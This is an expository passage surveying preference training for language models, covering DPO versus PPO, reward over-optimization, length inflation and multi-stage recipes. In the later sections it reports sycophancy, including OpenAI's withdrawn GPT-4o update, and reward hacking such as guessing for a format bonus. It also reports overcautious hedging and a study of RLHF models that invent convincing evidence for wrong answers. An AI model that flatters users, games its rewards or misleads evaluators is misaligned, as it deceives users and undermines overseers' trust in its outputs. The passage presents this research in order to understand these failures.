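Ivison and colleagues ran one of the broadest direct comparisons. They trained Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model, with both methods on five preference datasets, using at most 60,908 comparisons from each. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. Before preference training, the model scored 56.8.

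| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's conversations | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO did better on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average. The choice of data mattered much more, since the best and worst datasets were more than 6 points apart with either method.

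PPO's advantage over DPO also varied by category. It averaged 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, but only 0.1 in instruction following, although PPO led by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, one of the instruction-following tests. PPO was 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points on safety came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where DPO had done unusually badly.

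*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* found a clearer gap on Anthropic's conversations. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with each method and had GPT-4 compare the answers. It preferred PPO's in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, and called the rest ties. PPO's lead narrowed to 36% against 28% when the researchers used an iterative form of DPO, in which the policy writes new answers and a reward model picks the preferred ones.

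The same experiments show how much PPO depends on its settings. On introductory programming problems, a basic version with small batches cut a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised the rate to 44.4%. Comparing DPO with poorly tuned PPO could therefore make DPO look better than it is.

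Part of the difference between PPO and DPO comes from where their training answers come from. PPO is online, so it trains on answers from the current policy, while ordinary DPO is offline and uses a fixed set. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated this factor from the choice of loss. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 1,000 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT. For each prompt, a reward model scored the policy's answers, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. They varied how often they refreshed the model that wrote the answers.

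The table shows results on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o as the respective judges.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, refreshed every update | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 |

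Using fresh answers helped much more than switching from DPO to GRPO, and neither of the two online methods scored higher on both tests. The size of the gains is somewhat uncertain because the reward model favored long answers and the policies learned to write them, although the researchers corrected for length when choosing which version of each model to test. The experiment did not include PPO.

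For precise instructions that a program can check, the choice of method seems to matter more. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) found that GRPO consistently outperformed offline DPO when both used the same prompts and checking programs. Using DPO first and then GRPO gave the best results.

Changing DPO's loss has produced less reliable gains. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and 19 variants, five times each. None of the variants significantly outperformed DPO on grade-school mathematics after a correction for multiple tests. The correction was strict, and the top variant's average was 4 points higher than DPO's, so small or moderate improvements remain possible.

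Li's rankings also changed with model size. SimPO, a variant without a reference model, was 11.5 points worse than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters but 2 points better at 7 billion. All of this training used mathematics problems, so the results are weak evidence of which variant would work best on users' varied requests.

### Anthropic's weekly cycle

Online training in this sense uses new answers from the policy but keeps the reward model fixed. Anthropic's "iterated online RLHF" also collected new human judgments. Bai and colleagues wanted more comparisons of high-scoring answers, on which their reward models were least reliable, and a policy trained to score well should produce such answers.

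They therefore trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, and added the comparisons to the existing data. They then trained a new reward model on all the data and trained a new policy against it. In each round, they started a new policy instead of continuing to train the last one.

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied, which would have made the new comparisons less varied too. To reduce the problem, the researchers gave crowdworkers several versions of the model at once, from different rounds and different points in training.

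Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to earlier ones, but this did not prove that the cycle was responsible, because the new models also had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings. The researchers ran a controlled experiment with two 52-billion-parameter policies trained only for helpfulness. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the first batch of data. The other used the same number, split evenly among the first batch, comparisons of answers that an early reward model had selected, and comparisons of answers from the weekly models. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

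So fresh data helped even though the total amount of data did not increase. The experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from the weekly cycle, because two-thirds of the mixture was new and half of the new data came from the simpler selection method. The two policies were also trained on partly different prompts, which came from their respective comparison data.

InstructGPT relied less on this kind of repetition. OpenAI collected some comparisons of answers from PPO models, but most were of answers from supervised models.

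### What the training costs

OpenAI measured the compute for its 175-billion-parameter models in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a computer performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Training | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| SFT | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO-ptx | 60 | 1.6% |

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, investing in this training was more cost-effective than investing in larger models. These figures cover only compute, not the labelers' pay.

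Reinforcement learning itself may account for only a small part of the 60 petaflop/s-days. For every answer the policy generated, PPO-ptx also trained on eight passages of pretraining text, about two million in all. If each passage filled the model's window of roughly 2,000 tokens, they totaled about 4 billion tokens. GPT-3's pretraining used 300 billion tokens, so at the same compute per token, the passages alone would have taken about 50 petaflop/s-days.

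The share has since grown because, according to Lambert, developers train the newest models with far more reinforcement learning. They seldom publish a breakdown like OpenAI's, so it is hard to say by how much, but the amount of sampling gives some idea. InstructGPT's policy generated 256,000 answers during its whole training run. *DeepSeekMath* had about 144,000 questions, and one pass through them with 64 answers each would produce 9.2 million answers, 36 times as many, from a model with only 7 billion parameters.

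## What goes wrong when the reward is optimized too far

Over-optimization means training a policy against the reward model past the point where the real quality of its answers stalls or falls, even though its reward scores keep rising. Researchers often call this reward hacking, especially when the policy has found a specific weakness in the reward model, such as a preference for long answers.

### Why high scores mislead

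Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus a random error. Anyone who searches many answers for the highest score will tend to pick ones that are good but that the reward model also overrates. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the expected gain in quality is a fixed share of the gain in score:

*quality gain = score gain × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)*

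If the error variance equals the quality variance, an answer that scores 3 points above average is only 1.5 points better than average, and the other 1.5 points are error. If the error variance is a quarter of the quality variance, the answer is 2.4 points better.

In this simple case, a higher score still means higher expected quality, so a harder search raises expected quality by less than the score suggests but never lowers it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore attributes the eventual fall in quality mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if the longer answer is usually the better one in the labelers' comparisons, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. The policy then learns to write answers much longer than any in the data, where extra length has stopped improving quality.

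### Anthropic's split-data test

Researchers cannot detect this problem from a rising score, because the score itself has become unreliable. To check for it, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against the first model and scored the answers with both.

The two reward models agreed closely at first. After about 150,000 training samples they diverged, and the model used for training gave the policy higher scores than the other did. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. But the test can miss errors, because two models trained on similar data may overrate the same answers. As a separate check, crowdworkers judged the policies and found that they improved a great deal during training, but not in line with the reward model's predictions.

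The researchers also found that, for much of training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. A small change to a policy alters the expected reward in proportion to the size of the change, and the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size. Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes about four times the divergence. This relationship is for the reward model's score, and can continue after real quality has stopped improving.

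### Curves for the rise and fall

Tracing how quality changes during training takes many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a model in place of human labelers. They treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. As they optimized policies against a proxy, they could measure the gold score at any point.

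The gold score rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the results:

*best-of-n: gold score = d (α − β d)*

*reinforcement learning: gold score = d (α − β log d)*

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β (not the KL coefficient here) sets how strongly over-optimization reduces it.

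With best-of-n sampling and invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25. The exact divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. Picking the best of 22,000 answers raises *d* to 3 and lowers the gold score to 1.2, even though the proxy score is higher than it was at that peak.

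Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher peaks and less over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

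The experiments could not settle how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took up that question. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as:

*improvement ∝ √(smaller of log M and K)*

Here M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the initial policy brings no more improvement and risks over-optimization. Extra data raises the limit slowly. If improvement were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the improvement by only about 40%.

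They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies built on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. This is stronger evidence that peak scores grow slowly with M than that they follow the square root. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fit better than log M.

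Rafailov and others found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model (2024, cited by Aouad and colleagues).

Both sets of experiments use a model as the gold standard, so they capture the difference between two reward models but not the mistakes people make when judging answers. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. If labelers favor long, cautious or flattering answers, even a reward model that copies their preferences perfectly will reward those traits.

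### Longer answers

The best-documented example is that answers get longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT (people's judgments of long answers to general questions), from 203 to 257 on Stack (technical questions with preferences inferred from votes), and from 59 to 94 on RLCD (conversations with synthetic preferences).

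To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, the researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Among answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers had little room to grow because they were already near the length limit.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The table shows how often a simulated judge, built from OpenAI models, preferred each version to the supervised model.

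| Training or selection | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight supervised answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length reward did about as well as the learned one. This is partly a weakness of the evaluation, since the judge may also favor long answers. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because on WebGPT and RLCD, PPO with the length reward produced shorter answers than picking the longest of eight did, and the judge preferred them more often. Without the KL penalty, PPO with the length reward did worse on those two datasets. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to reach the target length by adding description.

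Several changes to training shortened the answers, at varying cost. These are the results on WebGPT, where the supervised model averaged 100 tokens:

| Change to PPO | Average tokens | Win rate against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 230 | 50% |
| Rescaling rewards by their running average and spread | 128 | 49% |
| Leaving long answers out of training | 127 | 48% |
| Tripling the KL coefficient | 120 | 45% |

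A direct length penalty was less dependable. On RLCD, it cut the average length from 94 tokens to 72, but the judge preferred the result to standard PPO's only 44% of the time. On the other two datasets, training with the penalty did not raise the reward.

Correcting the reward model's training data was also difficult. The researchers balanced the WebGPT comparisons so that the longer answer was preferred no more often than the shorter one. This lowered the correlation between the reward model's score and answer length from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. The original reward model had apparently learned little from this dataset apart from length. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation.

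Length inflation persists with newer reward models and policies. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO training of Qwen3-8B doubled the average answer length on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A method that rescales the rewards within each group of answers kept the average at 1,178 while raising the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8. This is a far better balance of length and quality than the 2023 penalties achieved. During training, answers first grew longer as quality improved, then shortened.

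The right length also depends on the request, so a fixed deduction per token is a crude correction. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) reports that such heuristic penalties shortened answers only to a limited extent. *CoLD* (2025) lists alternatives, including a method that scores length and quality separately and combines the scores differently for each query. Correcting only for length may leave other weaknesses open to exploitation, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that fixing one bias redirects optimization pressure.

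### Hedging and excessive caution

Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their reward model learned the labelers' preference for humble answers, which would help explain InstructGPT's evasive reply about the cannonball and the pumpkin. Hedging makes sense for uncertain questions, but a reward model that always rewards it will do so even when the answer is clear.

Anthropic's early policies, which recommended therapy to mildly unhappy users, had a similar problem. When Bai and colleagues scored a policy separately on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, its harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were well within the usual range. They concluded that the policy was over-optimized for harmlessness but probably under-optimized for helpfulness. So when training covers a broad set of prompts, no single stopping point is right for every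 kind of request.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or tell them what they want to hear. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites experiments by Sharma and colleagues in which annotators preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones a significant share of the time. Annotators do not have to do this often to affect a policy. If a reward model scores agreement 0.1 points higher on average, the optimal policy under InstructGPT's KL coefficient of 0.02 multiplies the odds of agreeing by e⁵, or about 150. Actual training stops well short of that optimum but moves in the same direction.

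*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that more preference data cannot solve sycophancy, because a comparison does not record whether the labeler chose an answer for being right or for being agreeable. That seems too strong, since labelers who can check facts will reject some agreeable errors, and developers can add other sources of reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes changing the training objective instead. Its method picks the policy closest to the one ordinary training would produce, subject to the limit that it agrees with users no more than the model did before training. This limit might also reduce agreement with users who are right.

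### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model that then powered much of ChatGPT, but had to withdraw it because of sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

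OpenAI trained its models with several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

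OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their feedback and behavior with other users'. The users who had the new version seemed to like it.

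The doubts came from expert testers at OpenAI, who talk with each new model before release. Some said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose the positive numbers over their impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday, April 27, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce it, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the longer account, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release, offer users an optional trial phase, and allow problems with a model's behavior to block a release even when the A/B results are good.

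OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so how much the thumbs signal contributed is unknown. The A/B test probably failed to catch the problem because it measured users' immediate approval, which was close to what the new signal had rewarded. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would be expected to do well on that test.

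### Wrong answers that look right

Users can recognize flattery once they look for it, but a policy that learns to hide its errors would be harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training can produce such a policy.

In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against two reward models, one based on people's judgments of such arguments and one on general chat preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs. Its reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, a stand-in for the simple checks people had used in a pilot study.

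The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience to judge answers from before and after PPO, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

PPO raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct. The table shows how often evaluators were wrong overall and how often they accepted a wrong output. The second measure covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after PPO.

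| Task and reward | All errors: before | After | Wrong outputs accepted: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators put in no less effort after the models were trained. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained coding model wrote tangled programs with fewer helper functions, which were hard to read but often passed every test an evaluator tried.

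Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later raised serious criticisms of the experiment's design in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that PPO had trained the question-answering model on stories cut to fewer than 500 tokens. Using GPT-4o, they estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models received none of the story. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could depend only on how plausible an argument sounded. The coding model also received incomplete descriptions of about a third of its problems.

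Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO, but had stayed near 50% in the original. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore also depended on the model or prompt.

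Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators cannot check a long text in a few minutes. This is a reasonable defense of the weak reward model but a poor defense of the shortened stories, because a developer who wants correct answers would let the policy read the full passage. The original paper did not mention either restriction.

The critics did not repeat the human study or retest the other two setups, so the measured error rates remain valid for the models that people judged. These rates are good evidence that training against a judge who cannot check the facts can make wrong answers more convincing. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens when the policy and the reward model have the information they need.

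### Early stopping, ensembles and fresh comparisons

The simplest general remedy is to stop training before quality falls. Choosing when to stop requires a measure other than the training reward, such as fresh human judgments or a reward model trained on separate comparisons. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given divergence the gold score was no higher than without the penalty, though they caution that this result may depend on their settings. Some developers limit exposure to the reward model by ending training with a short round of preference training.

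Another approach is to score each answer with several reward models and train the policy on their average or lowest score. The policy then gains little from an error that only one model makes. Aouad and colleagues cite several papers that found such methods helpful. The title of one, by Eisenstein, Nagpal and others (2023), states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some errors, which combining their scores cannot remove.

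Fresh comparisons can correct shared errors, because labelers see the answers that the current policy has learned to write. In Anthropic's controlled test, crowdworkers preferred the policy trained partly on newer comparisons, even though the total number was the same. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the possible benefit. If a developer covers the distance *d* in *k* equal rounds and retrains the reward model before each one, the final gold score rises by:

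*β d log k*

At the peak of a single run, the gold score equals β*d*, so four rounds covering the same total distance would multiply it by 1 + log 4, or about 2.4. This extrapolation is probably too optimistic. It assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and the researchers expected the formula to fail when each round is short. New comparisons also cannot correct the labelers' own preferences, such as one for agreeable answers.

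## Combining preference training with checkable rewards

A short program can check whether a response follows some instructions, such as a request for three paragraphs of fewer than 40 words each, without relying on anyone's taste. Flattery and padding will not help a response pass. Developers now train models on such checks as well as on preferences, and many recent changes to training recipes concern how to combine the two.

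### Counting words and judging tone

An ordinary reward model outputs a score without counting anything, such as the words in a paragraph. It learned to score from comparisons in which labelers weighed many qualities at once and may not have counted words either. A warm, well-written answer that exceeded a word limit may therefore often have beaten a dull answer that kept to it. On RewardBench 2, leading reward models were weakest at judging whether answers followed precise instructions, and general-purpose language models have similar trouble as judges. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for GPT-4.1 of 39.7 on precise instructions and 87.3 on safety.

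A verifiable reward replaces the score with a program. For the request above, the program splits the answer at blank lines, checks that there are three paragraphs, counts the words in each, and returns 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with a known one, and for code, it runs tests. But three paragraphs of gibberish would also pass if they were the right length, and these programs cannot check whether a condolence letter is kind.

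Rubric rewards cover some of the tasks that fall between those with fully checkable answers and those that depend on preference. A rubric lists the conditions that an answer to one particular prompt must meet. A program checks the conditions it can, and a model judge checks the rest, such as whether a dinner suggestion avoids shellfish because the user mentioned an allergy several turns earlier. Answering these narrow questions is easier than rating the whole answer, but the judge can still be wrong, and the rubric can leave out something that matters.

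A model can also exploit flaws in a reward that a program checks. When NVIDIA trained a model to repair software, the reward depended on hidden tests, which the model could have passed by copying the correct fix from the project's later history. To prevent this, the team deleted that history from the model's working copy and blocked downloads from GitHub, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

### From one pass to many specialists

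*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how developers have arranged these stages since InstructGPT. The table shows five of the recipes.

| Model | Year | Order of training |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | SFT, reward model, PPO |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | Six rounds of reward model, rejection sampling, SFT and DPO |
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | SFT, DPO, RL with verifiable rewards |
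| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | SFT, reasoning RL, SFT on selected answers, final RL |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 2026 | SFT, separate specialists, distillation into one model |

Meta's Llama 3 still relied heavily on human preferences. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training. In each round, annotators compared answers from two of the latest models and sometimes edited the better one to make a third answer, ranked above both. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. It then generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt with the best current model and used the reward model to pick one for supervised fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, Meta trained the model with DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons. Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and did better, especially at following precise instructions.

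Meta also used checkable signals for Llama 3, but to select training examples rather than to provide a reward. Training the largest model on code it had written did not help and could make it worse. Meta therefore ran the code, had the model revise solutions that failed, and kept only the examples that passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision.

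*Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes preference training with DPO followed by a last stage in which the model earned a reward only when a program verified its answer, on tasks such as mathematics problems. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 made reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the main part of training, as Lambert and Timbers describe it, and used supervised fine-tuning largely to pass on and refine what the model had learned that way.

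Training on all tasks at once then became a problem. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that as the number of tasks grows, each has fewer examples in a training batch and so a weaker training signal. Both teams instead trained separate specialist models, for example in mathematics, coding and search, and combined them into one model through multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

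In this method, the combined model (the student) writes an answer to a prompt, and the specialist for that kind of prompt (the teacher) calculates the probability it would have given each token. The token's advantage is:

*advantage = log (teacher's probability / student's probability)*

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the teacher gives it 0.40, the advantage is 0.69, and training makes the token more probable. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −1.39, and training makes it less probable. If the two probabilities are equal, the advantage is 0. The objective is the KL penalty from InstructGPT alone, with the teacher replacing the reference model. Every token gets its own signal, whereas a reward model or a program scores only the finished answer.

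Distillation from specialist models often needs no separate reward, because a specialist's probabilities already reflect the rewards it was trained on. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this reason for leaving verifiable rewards out when distilling twelve specialists. *Motif 3* (2026), with seven specialists, also leaves them out, while Xiaomi's team added them to the distillation signal by default.

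Xiaomi's results show where the method works well. The table lists the student's scores before distillation, the best teacher's scores, and the student's scores after distillation.

| Test | Before | Best teacher | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
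| Difficult chat requests (Arena-Hard) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

In mathematics and software repair, the student roughly matched the specialists. For the two chat tests, the best available teacher was the student's own earlier version, and creative writing got worse.

A student also learns little from a teacher whose good answers it would rarely write itself. In NVIDIA's experiments, two rounds of distillation closed 72% of the gap between student and teacher on IFBench, a test of precise instructions, but only 17% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* attributes the small gain to the teacher's extra training on another model's solutions, which the student had never seen. *MOPD* (2026) replaced the mathematics specialist with a stronger model from outside the training process. Training became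 unstable, and one version collapsed after about 18 steps.

The approach spread quickly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes combining more than ten specialists this way, replacing the mixed reinforcement learning stage in DeepSeek's previous recipe. But Lambert and Timbers list recent models whose reports do not mention the method, including Kimi K2.5 and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. A simpler alternative is to fine-tune the student on the specialists' correct answers. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) cites evidence that this can recover most of the gain when the specialists have not moved far from the student.

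### Rufus-Air's eight stages

Amazon used the older approach for Rufus-Air, training one model on one skill after another. After supervised fine-tuning on public data, the model went through seven reinforcement learning stages, each starting from the model produced by the previous stage. Chang and colleagues describe each stage in enough detail to show what the different rewards contributed.

| Stage | Source of the reward | Test | Before | After |
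|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Programs that check answers | Science questions (GPQA) | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Coding | Unit tests | Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction following | Programs and a model judge | Precise instructions (IFBench) | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| General tool use | Program that checks a database | Customer service (Tau2-Retail) | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Coding with tools | Tests run on the finished work | Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 65.6 | 67.8 |
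| Web search | Model judge with a known answer | Web research (BrowseComp) | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| RLHF | Reward model | Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 38.6 | 53.0 |

The team ordered the stages largely by how easily the model could game the reward. Putting the least reliable reward last gives the model less time to exploit it. Instruction following came early, even though it used a model judge, because the team thought the task was close enough to what the model already did to leave little room for gaming. They saw no serious gaming in that stage. In the web-search stage, the team offered a small bonus for putting a final answer in the required format, but removed it after the model learned to get the bonus by guessing without searching.

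This order does not protect earlier gains, since every stage changes the same parameters. The software-repair score rose to 67.8 but fell back to 65.6 in the finished model. The team did not run that test between the last two stages, so either stage could have caused the drop. They say that earlier experiments and the available compute influenced the order, which worked but may not be the best. They did not try training specialist models and combining them.

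### Rewarding an answer only if it meets every condition

The instruction-following stage used two sets of prompts, both largely written by language models. The first had 14,000 single requests, each with two to six conditions that a program could check. For example, a request could require exactly three paragraphs, each under 40 words, with "therefore" used exactly once. A language model combined conditions from a handwritten list and wrote the Python function that checks each one.

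The second set had 13,000 conversations averaging 6.1 turns. A language model played a user who tried to make the assistant fail by adding instructions, changing earlier ones and introducing distractions. Some conversations began with instructions that the assistant had to keep following even when the user challenged them. The final answer had to meet an average of 2.7 conditions per conversation. A program checked some of these conditions, and a model judge checked others.

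An answer earned a reward only if it met every condition, so the model could not make up for a missed word limit by meeting the other conditions. This makes rewards scarce. If a model meets each of six conditions 80% of the time, independently, it meets all six only 26% of the time. If it meets each one 30% of the time, it meets all six less than once in a thousand attempts. The team used GRPO with 16 answers per prompt, and a group in which every answer fails provides no training signal. They therefore removed prompts that the language model used to build the data could not satisfy in four attempts, and prompts that the policy already satisfied more than 80% of the time.

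The score on IFBench rose by 14 points, and the score on Multi-challenge, a test of long conversations, rose from 31.1 to 55.8. Reasoning scores changed little. The gains were smaller when the team skipped the reasoning stage and ran the same stage directly after supervised fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model has to reason about a complicated set of conditions before it can satisfy them.

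Answers also became shorter, because extra text earned no reward and could break a condition. This depended on the rubrics containing only requirements. When the team added about ten conditions per prompt for optional content, the model began writing long, repetitive answers to cover as many of them as possible. Rubrics can therefore cause the same length problem as reward models, even when nobody has expressed a preference for length.

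### Preference training on a narrow set of prompts

None of these stages rewarded an answer for being pleasant to read or checked the final answer for harmful or incoherent text. Answers had also grown longer over much of the training without becoming more useful. The RLHF stage was meant to address these three problems.

It used no new human labels. The reward came from an existing open model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2. A penalty lowered the scores of overlong answers, but only when those scores were positive. A Bradley–Terry reward model has no fixed zero point, so whether a long answer was penalized depended partly on the arbitrary level of scores for its prompt.

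Choosing the prompts proved difficult, and Chang and colleagues report three failures:

- Training on all the prompts from Anthropic's conversations made the model worse at coding and following instructions. The team then removed examples with missing or degenerate answers.
- The more varied prompts from HelpSteer3 were hard for the reward model to score consistently. The reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.
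- Prompts with complex instructions or tool use were unsuitable, because the reward model could not reliably tell whether an answer had met the conditions.

The Rufus-Air team chose the 75,815 Anthropic prompts that remained after filtering. These prompts are simpler than HelpSteer3's, and the preferred answers in the Anthropic dataset average 79 tokens, compared with 439 in HelpSteer3. Rufus-Air uses the preference reward only for the kind of request that the reward model can judge reliably and other rewards for the rest, whereas InstructGPT used a single reward model for every kind of request.

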